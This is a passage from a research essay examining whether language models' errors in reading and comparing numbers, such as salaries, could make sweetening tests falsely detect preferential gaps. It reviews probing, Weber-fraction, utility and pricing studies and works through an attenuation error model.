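| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Groups of up to three | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Groups of up to three | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Groups of up to three | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Single digits | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Single digits | 50.0% | 96.4% |

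The probes were right more than 93% of the time for every model, including the ones whose answers were no better than guessing. So the hidden states contained the information, but the models mostly failed to use it in their answers.

According to other sources, four of the seven models read numbers as single digits and three group digits. All four single-digit models had higher probe accuracy than the other three, but they included the models with the best and the worst answers. Seven models are too few to show that tokenization caused this. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that encodes numbers well will also answer well.

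The gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' is partly an artifact of the comparison. The probes were trained on 8,000 examples in exactly this format, while the models were given one example in the prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same task, their average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, close to the probes' accuracy. The models may have been unable to use the information only because they hadn't been trained on the task. Yuchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can find information the model doesn't use in its answers.

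There is some evidence that the internal comparison matters. Models whose first three layers supported more accurate probes tended to answer more accurately. When fine-tuning also rewarded the model for making the probe accurate, average accuracy rose further, to 94.8%. Mistral-7B improved from 95.7% to 99.3%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

Some of the wrong answers came from position bias rather than from misjudging the numbers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, which is why they scored about 50%. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2-7B switched to always naming the first number, because it was copying the position of the example's answer. Giving the models five examples with the answer in alternating positions mostly removed this bias from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B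 kept its own position bias.

The gap between hidden states and answers matters for sweetening tests in two ways. Even if a probe can detect that $50,250 is more than $50,000, the difference may not affect which job the model chooses. And if a model answers wrongly when asked which salary is higher, the higher salary could still affect its choice, since the hidden states may contain information that didn't reach the answer.

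### Accuracy when the numbers are close

Sweeteners are small by design, so the two numbers in a sweetening test are close together, and Yuchi and colleagues found the most errors when numbers were close. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini made mistakes at every distance. For numbers within about 7% of each other, they got 75% to 85% right, and the open models were near chance. Adding up to five solved examples didn't fix this.

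To get outside the 7% range, a raise on $50,000 would have to be about $3,600, which is not a small improvement. But these accuracy figures are for mixed notations, and the same models made no errors when the notation matched. An experimenter should therefore write both salaries the same way. Comparing "$50k" with "$50,250" might cause errors that writing "$50,000" would avoid, although Yuchi and colleagues tested only scientific notation.

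They also trained a second kind of probe to measure how precisely the hidden states encode the size of a single number. This probe estimates the number's logarithm from the hidden state at the number's last token. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. An error of 2.3% on a $50,000 salary is $1,150, more than four times the $250 raise.

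When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing these estimates identified the larger one no better than chance. The probes that predicted the comparison directly did better, and much better for four of the seven models. So when prompted to compare two numbers, those models seem to do more than estimate two sizes and subtract.

A sweetening test puts the two salaries in separate prompts, so it doesn't require the model to compare them directly. The imprecise size estimates are therefore probably more relevant than the accurate comparisons.

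The model may still be able to distinguish the two salaries, because the exact digits are in the prompt and the probe may miss information that the model encodes in another form. Sandoval cites work by Amit Levy and Mor Geva, who found that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. Such a model could represent every digit of 50,250 and still represent the amount only roughly.

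### One correct answer and consistent accuracy

Getting a comparison right once doesn't show that a model gets it right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and had each of 18 models answer every question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

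The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on whole families. The gap was larger for weaker models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91.2% on single tries and 63.0% on families.

Few of these questions are about numbers. More than half involve images, and only five of the 136 families cover magnitude, comparison and units. Another five cover sorting, and three cover basic arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for these topics. On a broader group of 40 mathematical and algorithmic families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on whole families and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3%, but that group also includes tasks such as reversing strings and following formatting rules. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results overstate how often models fail on everyday questions.

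The results are more useful for showing what kinds of errors to expect. On average, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were almost all of the first kind. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times.

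If a model always misjudges which of two particular salaries is larger, repeating the same prompt won't reveal the error. The consistent answers would look like a stable preference. Occasional errors are easier to notice because they make the answers vary.

Testing a model on a similar pair of numbers may not help much in predicting whether it will misjudge the original pair. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four, and failing one only weakly predicted failing the others. Llama 3.1 8B likewise compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly but 8.7 and 8.12 correctly. Different models also tended to fail the same question within a family, so agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared error.

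A model's score can depend heavily on how much it reasons before answering. On the 40 mathematical and algorithmic families, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 98.3% at its highest reasoning setting to 57.2% at its lowest, while Gemini 4 Neon fell only from 97.5% to 95.8%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 69.6% at high effort and 2.2% with no reasoning.

Comparisons may depend less on reasoning than other tasks. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points on the task families about magnitude, comparison and units, compared with 21.6 points on sorting. It's unclear without the underlying scores whether the models were already doing well on those families or kept failing them. An experimenter who turns reasoning off to get quick one-letter choices can't assume that a model compares numbers as well as it does with reasoning on.

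A model that reasons step by step can also give a final answer that doesn't match its working. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly from the smallest models. In 42 of these failures, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different answer.

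## Insensitivity to scale and to small increases

A model can rank $50,250 above $50,000 every time and still choose accounting over clowning exactly half the time, as it did before the raise. One possible explanation is that its hidden states don't represent the extra $250 in any form that can affect the choice. Another is that the model represents the $250 but values it so little that the choice share hardly moves. A third is that the model represents and values the $250, but the extra money doesn't settle how accounting compares with clowning. The model has a preferential gap only in this third case. It may instead have a threshold of discrimination in valuing, so that it treats two options as equal whenever their values differ by less than some amount.

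### How hidden states encode size

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two magnitudes is a fixed proportion of their size. Someone who can just tell 12 from 10 can just tell 120 from 100. That proportion, here 0.2, is the Weber fraction. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and later in Qwen2.5 7B.

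Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences and measured the distances between the resulting hidden states in three models. A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one at every main layer of all three. On a logarithmic scale, distance depends on the ratio of two numbers, so 1 is as far from 2 as 500 is from 1,000. The pattern also held for durations and lengths in Llama and Mistral. Cacioli suggests that it comes from the training text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones, but did not test this by training a model on different text.

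If the same scale extends to salaries, the $250 raise on $50,000 covers a distance of about 0.005, compared with 0.18 for a $10,000 raise and 0.69 for a doubling. The distance for the $250 raise is small but not zero, so compression alone doesn't erase it. Lyu and colleagues found much weaker separation between large and small changes, perhaps partly because they averaged over whole records, while Cacioli looked at the number itself.

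To test whether behavior follows Weber's law, Cacioli needed comparisons that the models would sometimes get wrong. The main task therefore used expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" instead of plain pairs of digits.

| Model | Accuracy on the main task | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.201 | 0.039 to 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.179 | 0.037 to 1.533 |
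| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.529 | Not given |

People have Weber fractions of about 0.10 to 0.25 for numbers, so Llama and Qwen seem similar to people in this respect. Mistral doesn't, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

Llama was right 75.2% of the time when the quantities differed by only 5%, and the intervals are very wide, so these results don't show that it can't detect a raise of less than 20%. It was also wrong about one time in ten even when one quantity was three times the other. That looks more like trouble converting phrases such as "three dozen" into numbers than an imprecise sense of size.

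Plain digit pairs appeared only as a control, and Llama and Qwen got 99.9% of them right. Mistral scored 50.0% because it kept choosing the same position, which Cacioli attributes to its instruction training. But Mistral was nearly perfect on the digit pairs in another part of the same study, and the same version scored at least 99.9% in Cacioli's study of jumps in number representations, so the failure probably depended on the prompt.

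Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at comparing durations or distances, although their hidden states followed the logarithmic pattern for both. But the questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", and the hidden states for equal amounts in different units were not especially similar. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not run that version. The models may have failed to convert the units. An experimenter who sweetens a job with extra vacation should therefore use the same unit in both offers, such as "15 days" and "16 days".

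To check whether Llama uses this representation, Cacioli shifted its hidden states along the direction that tracked size and measured how its comparisons changed. At an early layer, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At the later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had little more effect than a random shift. Finding the salary with a hidden-state probe in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the salary influences the choice.

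### Jumps when a number gains a digit

The jumps that Cacioli found when a number gains a digit were about 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10, depending on the model. At 15 and 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, there was little or no jump. There was also no jump between cold and hot temperatures, so a familiar division in meaning wasn't enough to produce one.

The jump also affected how strongly models favored the right answer when they compared two numbers. For pairs equally far apart on a logarithmic scale, the average gap between the scores of the two answers in Llama was 8.39 when the numbers had different digit counts and 7.77 when they had the same count. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen showed smaller differences in the same direction. All four models were almost always right in either case, so the effect would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

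A raise that adds a digit to the salary might therefore also have an outsized effect on choices, but the evidence is indirect. Cacioli measured comparisons of bare numbers, not judgments of how good a job is, and the extra confidence disappeared for the closest pairs. An experimenter can easily avoid the problem by keeping the number of digits constant.

Number representations also change with the task, so results from comparisons may not apply to choices. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examined the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, order and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-Math, different tasks used largely separate directions in the hidden states, but the relative spacing of the numbers stayed similar. If that holds for larger numbers, the compressed spacing found in comparisons would probably remain when a model judges a salary, even if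 the model represents the salary differently in the two tasks.

### Diminishing value

A model that reads every number perfectly may still barely respond to a small increase. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that stands for how much the model favors it. They assumed that utility varies randomly from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

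P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Equal means give 50%, and a larger difference or a smaller variance gives a more lopsided choice.

For outcomes that consist of N units of something, such as N lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here a measures how much the model's utility responds to quantity, and b sets the overall level. The curve often fitted very well. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69a to utility, whether N goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000, so each extra unit adds less as N grows.

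Suppose a model's utility for salary follows this curve with a = 1, each option has a variance of 1, and accounting and clowning start with equal utility. The b terms then cancel. A 1% raise adds ln 1.01, or about 0.00995, to the utility of accounting. Dividing by √2 gives 0.00704, and Φ(0.00704) is about 0.503. The table repeats the calculation for other raises and gives the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of detecting each change at the usual 5% significance level.

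| Raise | Choice share after the raise | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.501 | About 990,000 |
| 1% | 0.503 | About 250,000 |
| 10% | 0.527 | About 2,700 |
| 20% | 0.551 | About 740 |
| 100% | 0.688 | About 50 |

These counts assume the experimenter knows that the original share is exactly one half. Otherwise the experimenter must test the original choice too, and detecting a 1% raise takes roughly 500,000 trials in each round. The $250 raise is 0.5%, so a test with 20 trials per pair, like those of Ajayi and colleagues, would have almost no chance of detecting it.

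This model makes no mistake about numbers, and it is indifferent by construction, so it has no preferential gap. Any raise shifts its choices in the right direction, but a test of ordinary size would probably still misclassify its indifference as a gap.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If a were 5 instead of 1, a 1% raise would bring the share to about 0.514, and 10,000 trials would be enough. Only the ratio of a to the size of the random variation matters, so a model with a weak preference for money and a model with very noisy choices can give the same result.

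A logarithmic curve also doesn't show why the value diminishes. A model might read the amounts accurately and value each extra dollar less, as many people do. Or it might value every dollar equally but work from a compressed representation of the amount. Both would produce the same curve, so fitting a utility function to choices can't separate a number error from a feature of the model's preferences.

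### Utilities for different numbers of lives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this kind of measurement with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Many of the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved. For a given religion, country or species, the estimated utility almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 (1 is a perfect match in order).

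So these models represent quantity and give it some value. The correlation doesn't measure how much value, though, because the size of each step doesn't affect it. The quantities were also far apart. Zhou and Ackerman's example outcomes involve 1, 2, 60 or 1,000 lives, and no step between those numbers is close to a 1% increase.

Zhou and Ackerman's published utilities allow a rough estimate of *a*. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian had a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 had a utility of 2.49. Dividing the difference by ln 1,000 gives an *a* of about 0.73. For Kimi K2.5, two humans had a utility of 1.82 and 60 humans had 2.36, which gives about 0.16. They fitted religions and species separately, so the two values aren't strictly comparable. With variances of 1, detecting a 1% increase would take about 460,000 trials at DeepSeek's value and nearly 10 million at Kimi's.

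Some of the utilities flatten faster than a logarithm. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving two cockroaches instead of one added 0.36 to the utility, while saving 60 instead of two added only 0.19. On a logarithmic curve, the second increase would have added about five times as much as the first. This is a single example from the extreme end of one model's ranking, so it may be partly noise.

The variances of 1 are probably too large. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to 0 when they collected the choices, which removes one source of randomness. With variances of 1, the formula also predicts that Kimi would choose to save 60 humans over two only 65% of the time, which is hard to believe of a model that can read both numbers.

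The formula's assumption that each option's utility varies independently may also contribute to that odd prediction. Suppose most of the variation comes from how much weight a model gives to humans compared with elephants. When both options are humans, the variation affects both equally and cancels out, so the model picks the larger number almost every time. When the choice is between humans and elephants, the variation doesn't cancel out, and adding a few humans hardly changes how often the model picks them.

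Likewise, a model could choose accounting at $50,250 over accounting at $50,000 every time, and so pass a dominance check, while its choices between accounting and clowning vary too much for a $250 raise to have a detectable effect. Passing the check shows only that the model registers the raise when the two salaries are side by side.

"Value" here means only an effect on choices. Zhou and Ackerman also told the models that if they wrote well, a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. Blind judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models directly to try harder did improve the writing. The number of lives saved can thus affect a model's choices without affecting how hard it tries in other tasks.

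### Sensitivity to payments and prices

Results on choices about money are mixed. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model acted as a user's assistant and accepted or rejected payments of €0.10 to €1,000 in return for the user waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful shock. Each model answered every question five times.

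Most models rejected offers below a fairly sharp threshold and accepted those above it. For an hour's wait, the payment that a model accepted half the time ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the illustrative case with a = 1, the payment would have to be about 37 times as large to raise the share of offers accepted from 10% to 90%. Models with sharp thresholds must respond to money more strongly than in that case, at least near the threshold.

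With a sharp threshold, a sweetener's effect depends on the starting amount. An extra euro could change GPT-4o's answer near €5.32, its threshold for an hour's wait, but would probably do nothing at €50, where it already accepts. A sweetening test starts from a balanced choice, so it should start near the threshold, where an increase is most likely to change the answer. But Cedro and colleagues spaced their payments about 10% apart when they estimated the thresholds, so they have no evidence about whether a 0.5% increase would change the answer.

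In a few cases, more money made an offer less attractive. Some models suddenly rejected payments of €10, €100 or €1,000, most noticeably DeepSeek V3 for waiting and Llama 3.3 70B for hunger. The prompt always gave both euros and cents, so a round payment presumably appeared as "10 euros and 0 cents". This unusual wording may have led to the rejections, but Cedro and colleagues don't establish the cause. A sweetener that brought a payment up to exactly €10 could therefore make a model less likely to accept the offer.

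Most of the models also tended to reject money for an inconvenience of zero, such as €1,000 for waiting no minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, models often said the offer was suspicious. If those explanations are accurate, the models had read the number correctly and drawn a conclusion from it. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced these rejections and many of those at round amounts. It also changed the thresholds, and Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55 for an hour's wait. Reasoning therefore doesn't simply remove errors from a fixed preference.

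Shopping experiments suggest that models can respond to much smaller differences when the options are nearly identical and their prices are shown together. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products and added a sales claim to one of them, such as "Only a few left in stock." They then raised that product's price until models chose it half the time. They tested six versions of the claim, and with each one, models chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price increase needed to cancel the claim's effect ranged from 21.4% down to 1.6%, or about $1.60 on $100 headphones.

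The effect of price on choices also varies between models. *PriceBench* (2026) studied models as booking agents and found 21 that clearly preferred lower prices. A linear curve fitted 10 of them best, a logarithmic curve fitted another 10, and one was a tie. With a linear response, $10 off has the same effect at $800 as at $100, but with a logarithmic response it has only about an eighth of the effect. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were in the linear group, so we can't assume diminishing value for every model. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found a third pattern, in which being clearly cheaper helped an option but further price cuts added little.

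*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which tested vision models on images of store shelves, provides the clearest case of a model reading a number but giving it little weight. Without instructions about money, the commercially hosted models read a product's price on 99% to 100% of shelves but chose by product rather than price. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, all three models became less likely to choose a product as its price rose.

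When acting as budget shoppers, two of the models were about as sensitive to price as people are in published studies, where a 1% price increase reduces a brand's sales by 2.62% on average. If choice shares responded in the same proportion, a 1% price cut would raise a 50% share to about 51.3%. Detecting that increase would take more than 11,000 trials, so a model as price-sensitive as people are could appear insensitive to a 1% sweetener.

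The format of a question can also make a model less sensitive to quantity. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some people to save others. When the dilemma was presented in text, most models became more willing to act as the number saved rose relative to the number sacrificed. Llama 3.2 90B acted 10% of the time when saving one person meant sacrificing ten, and 60% of the time when the numbers were reversed. When the models saw the dilemma as an image, their choices often changed less with the numbers. A text description of the image largely restored the original pattern, so the weaker response to images can't simply reflect settled indifference to the number of lives.

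### Amounts judged alone and side by side

Sensitivity to an amount can also depend on whether the model has other amounts to compare it with. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, on a scale from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted the ratings with a power curve, in which an exponent of 1 means doubling the amount doubles the rating and an exponent near 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating.

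When each amount appeared in its own prompt, the exponents for nine models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.01, doubling a win raises its rating by less than 1%. Even small amounts often received nearly the highest possible rating, so larger amounts could not be rated much higher.

Marks and Vollberg gave GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 the same task with more context. The exponents rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models could see their own earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is almost linear, when all the amounts appeared together in one prompt. The numbers were equally readable in every condition, so the extreme compression came from how the models used the rating scale when they had nothing to compare an amount with.

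Choices were less compressed than isolated ratings. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the safe option, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o Mini, however, took the gamble 56.6% of the time when the two options were worth the same and 53.6% of the time when the gamble was worth less. An experimenter who looked only at those two shares might infer a preferential gap, although the model may just have been insensitive to the amounts.

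A sweetening test falls between Marks and Vollberg's conditions because the model can compare the new accounting salary with the clowning salary but not with the old accounting salary. To respond to the raise, the model has to favor accounting slightly more when it pays $5,250 more than clowning than when it pays $5,000 more.

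## How a number error can look like a preference gap

Suppose a model rates accounting at $50,000 and clowning at $45,000 as equally good, and picks each half the time. If it always read salaries correctly, a raise for the accountant would increase the share of trials in which it picks accounting by some amount *s*. But suppose it reads the raise correctly in only a fraction *r* of trials, reads it backwards in a fraction *e*, and misses it in the rest.

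The prompt with the new salary doesn't mention the old one, so "backwards" here means that the higher figure makes the accounting job look worse than the lower figure would have. If the model misses the raise, the higher figure makes no difference.

### A simple error model

Accounting's share is 0.5 + *s* when the model registers the raise, 0.5 − *s* when it reads the raise backwards, and 0.5 when it misses it. The average share is therefore

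r(0.5 + s) + e(0.5 − s) + (1 − r − e)(0.5) = 0.5 + (r − e)s.

The experimenter sees a shift of (*r* − *e*)*s* instead of *s*. The attenuation factor, *r* − *e*, is the fraction of the sweetener's true effect that remains after the errors.

The experimenter can't observe *r* and *e* directly, but can ask the model which salary is higher. Suppose the model makes the same errors on this question, and guesses whenever it misses the difference. It then answers correctly every time it registers the difference and half the time it misses it, so its accuracy *a* is

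a = r + (1 − r − e)/2 = (1 + r − e)/2.

Rearranging gives *r* − *e* = 2*a* − 1. At 90% accuracy, 80% of the sweetener's effect remains, and at 50% accuracy, none does.

Suppose *s* is 0.30, *r* is 0.60 and *e* is 0.20. The model would get 70% of the questions right, and the attenuation factor would be 0.40. Accounting's share would rise from 0.50 to 0.62 instead of 0.80. With 20 trials, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.11, so the shift of 0.12 is about one standard error.

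The table gives results for other error rates, with *s* still at 0.30. The last column gives the chance that 20 independent trials differ significantly from an even split. At the usual 5% level, this requires at least 15 choices of the same job.

| Registered (*r*) | Backwards (*e*) | Accuracy on the question | Share after the raise | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 80% |
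| 0.80 | 0.00 | 90% | 0.74 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.62 | 17% |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 70% | 0.62 | 17% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.38 | 17%, mostly in the wrong direction |

In the main example, the experimenter would miss the shift about five times in six, and would probably conclude that an indifferent model has a preferential gap. The experimenter would need about 134 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, compared with about 20 for a model that reads every salary correctly. If the experimenter also has to measure the original share, each round needs about 270 trials.

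Dividing the observed shift by the attenuation factor recovers the true effect on average, since 0.12 divided by 0.40 is 0.30. But it also raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.28, so the corrected estimate is no more convincing than the original. The factor is uncertain too, because an accuracy of 70% on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which gives the factor of 0.40 a standard error of about 0.20.

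No correction works when *r* equals *e*, because the share then stays at one half however strongly the model values money. The share also stays at one half for a model with a real gap, because its *s* is zero. The shift alone can't distinguish these cases, however many trials are run.

### What the error model assumes

The calculation starts from an indifferent model, but a model that always gives the same letter will also choose each option half the time if the options appear equally often in each order. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with 20 trials in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, so it chose each option half the time. A sweetener too weak to change the letter would leave that share at one half and look like evidence of a preference gap.

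DeepSeek V4 Flash gave mostly the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, and Opus 4.8 did so on 11. A balanced model would by chance do this on about a third of dilemmas, so a few cases don't prove anything. In a setup that allowed more reasoning, the proportion fell to 22% for both models. Experimenters can check for this by reporting each order separately before pooling them.

The formula also assumes that reading a raise backwards lowers the share by as much as reading it correctly increases it. This is reasonable when the share starts at 0.50, but not when it starts at 0.80. A change in score that raises a share from 0.50 to 0.80 would raise a share of 0.80 to only 0.94, while the opposite change would lower it to 0.50. With the same error rates as before, the average share would rise by only about two percentage points.

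Even from a balanced start, the two effects might differ in size. When Marks and Vollberg showed models one amount at a time, eight of nine rated wins more strongly than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 nearly the highest possible rating, but rated equally large losses about half as strongly. If a backward reading had half the effect of a correct one, the shift in the main example would be 0.15 instead of 0.12. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models made choices, so it may not matter much in a sweetening test.

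A model that misses a difference may favor one position instead of guessing at random. Yuchi and colleagues found two models that named the second number almost every time. These models would score 70% if the larger number came second in 70% of the questions. The formula would then give an attenuation factor of 0.40 for a model that ignored both numbers. Putting the larger number first in half the questions brings the accuracy to 50% and the factor to the correct value of zero.

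Allowing the answer "equal" causes a different problem. If the model in the main example said "equal" whenever it missed the difference, and the experimenter counted this as wrong, its accuracy would be 60% and the formula would give a factor of 0.20, half the true value.

The errors may also depend on the salaries rather than vary from trial to trial. Suppose the experimenter tests ten pairs of jobs, and the model always reads six of the raises correctly, misses two and reads two backwards. The average share is still 0.62, but the experimenter would find six cases of indifference, two apparent gaps and two jobs that seem to become less attractive when the pay goes up.

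The trials Ajayi and colleagues ran at temperature 0 also mostly repeat the same answers, so the standard error of 0.11 for 20 independent trials doesn't apply to them.

### Amounts judged together and separately

The most doubtful assumption is that a model makes the same errors in the choice as on the numeracy question. The numeracy question shows $50,000 and $50,250 together, but the choice between accounting and clowning never shows them together. A model could therefore answer the numeracy question correctly every time and still treat the two accounting jobs as equally good. The formula would predict a share of 0.80, and the experimenter would observe 0.50. The experimenter would seem to have ruled out number errors, and so would be more confident of a preference gap.

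Ajayi and colleagues make a similar distinction. A model that picks the better version of an outcome 90% of the time when shown both may still choose inconsistently when each version is paired with something else.

Psychologists have studied this difference in people. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes two applicants to a business school, one with a test score of 610 and one with 590. Anyone who sees both scores and knows that higher is better will favor the first applicant. But people who see only one applicant have to judge the score from what they know about the test.

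If raters each see only one of two applicants, with scores of 610 and 590, and know only that higher is better, they have no basis for rating 610 above 590, so both applicants should get about the same rating. If they also know that the average is 500, both scores look good. If the average is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. If they know the best and worst possible scores, they can place each score on the scale, and the 20-point difference matters more when scores run from 550 to 650 than when they run from 400 to 800.

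Hsee and colleagues describe these as simplified cases, since people usually know something about the range. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about salaries, so it should be better able to judge one salary alone than a person facing an unfamiliar test. But that may not help with a small raise. If a model judged salaries on a scale from $20,000 to $200,000, a $250 raise would be about 0.14% of the range.

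People can give less weight to an attribute that is hard to judge alone than to one that is easy to judge. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only the smaller one offered more on average than students who saw only the larger one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

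Hsee found a clearer effect with job candidates. One had written 70 programs in a particular computer language and had a grade average of 3.0, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered slightly more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200), but students who saw only one offered the experienced candidate much less ($26,800 against $32,700). *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a replication, again found a difference when people saw one candidate, but no reliable difference when they saw both. This supports the claim that seeing the candidates together changes the offers, but not that it reverses which candidate is offered more.

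Numbers seem especially hard to judge without a comparison. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that in studies of consumer products, the attribute that people could judge only by comparison was almost always quantitative. In a sweetening test, the clowning salary provides only a partial comparison.

An improvement can make an option less attractive even when no one misreads it. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw two dinnerware sets separately, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets together, the preference reversed. They presumably could count the pieces in either case, so a numeracy test would not have predicted the result.

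Similar effects occur in language models. Marks and Vollberg repeated their experiment with percentage changes in stock prices instead of small cash prizes. When GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 saw one change at a time, doubling it raised the strength of the rating by only about 20% to 35%. When they saw all the changes together, doubling a change nearly doubled the rating.

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) tested whether models value a whole at least as much as one of its parts. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Each prompt described one policy and one tax, and they estimated each policy's value from the tax at which most votes turned to no. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improvements to a whole region less than the same improvements to the local watershed inside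 it.

In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 valued the region at $919 a year and the watershed at $1,620. GPT-4o's reversals were small enough to be noise, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. Alexander and Kling didn't ask the models to compare the region and watershed directly, so it's unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 would have made the same mistake if it had seen both together.

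The same study shows more directly that results from one question may not transfer to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. But when Alexander and Kling asked for the most that a household earning $100,000 should pay, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650. The prompt always listed "No" first, so a bias toward the second option may explain some of the yes votes.

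An experimenter could try to solve the problem by showing the old accounting offer alongside the new one and the clown job, but the extra option could itself affect the choice between the other two. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two. Their index of stability, on which 1 means no change, averaged 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. Starting from an even split, Llama's average corresponds to a shift to about 54% and 46%, and Gemma's to about 94% and 6%. The old accounting offer is worse than the new one but not clearly worse than clowning, so its effect could differ. Still, an experimenter who added it could not attribute a new preference to the raise alone.

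### Estimating errors without right answers

A numeracy question may not measure the relevant errors, but researchers can instead estimate them from the choices themselves. Li (2025) did this for judgments with no answer key in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*. For each of five types of text, such as poems and advertising slogans, six models compared 100 texts two at a time and in both orders.

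Li's simplest model assumes that one text in each pair is truly better and that each answer is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the others. Both answers are then right with probability (1 − ε)², and both are wrong with probability ε². The two answers conflict with probability

c = 2ε(1 − ε), which gives ε = (1 − √(1 − 2c))/2.

If a model contradicted itself on 32% of pairs, for instance, its error rate would be 20%. In the sweetening example, 60% of the sweetener's effect would then remain.

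To estimate ε, Li also scores each text by its wins and losses, then looks for the error rate that best reproduces how far these scores depart from a perfect ranking. For ChatGPT's judgments of short poems, this rate was 13%.

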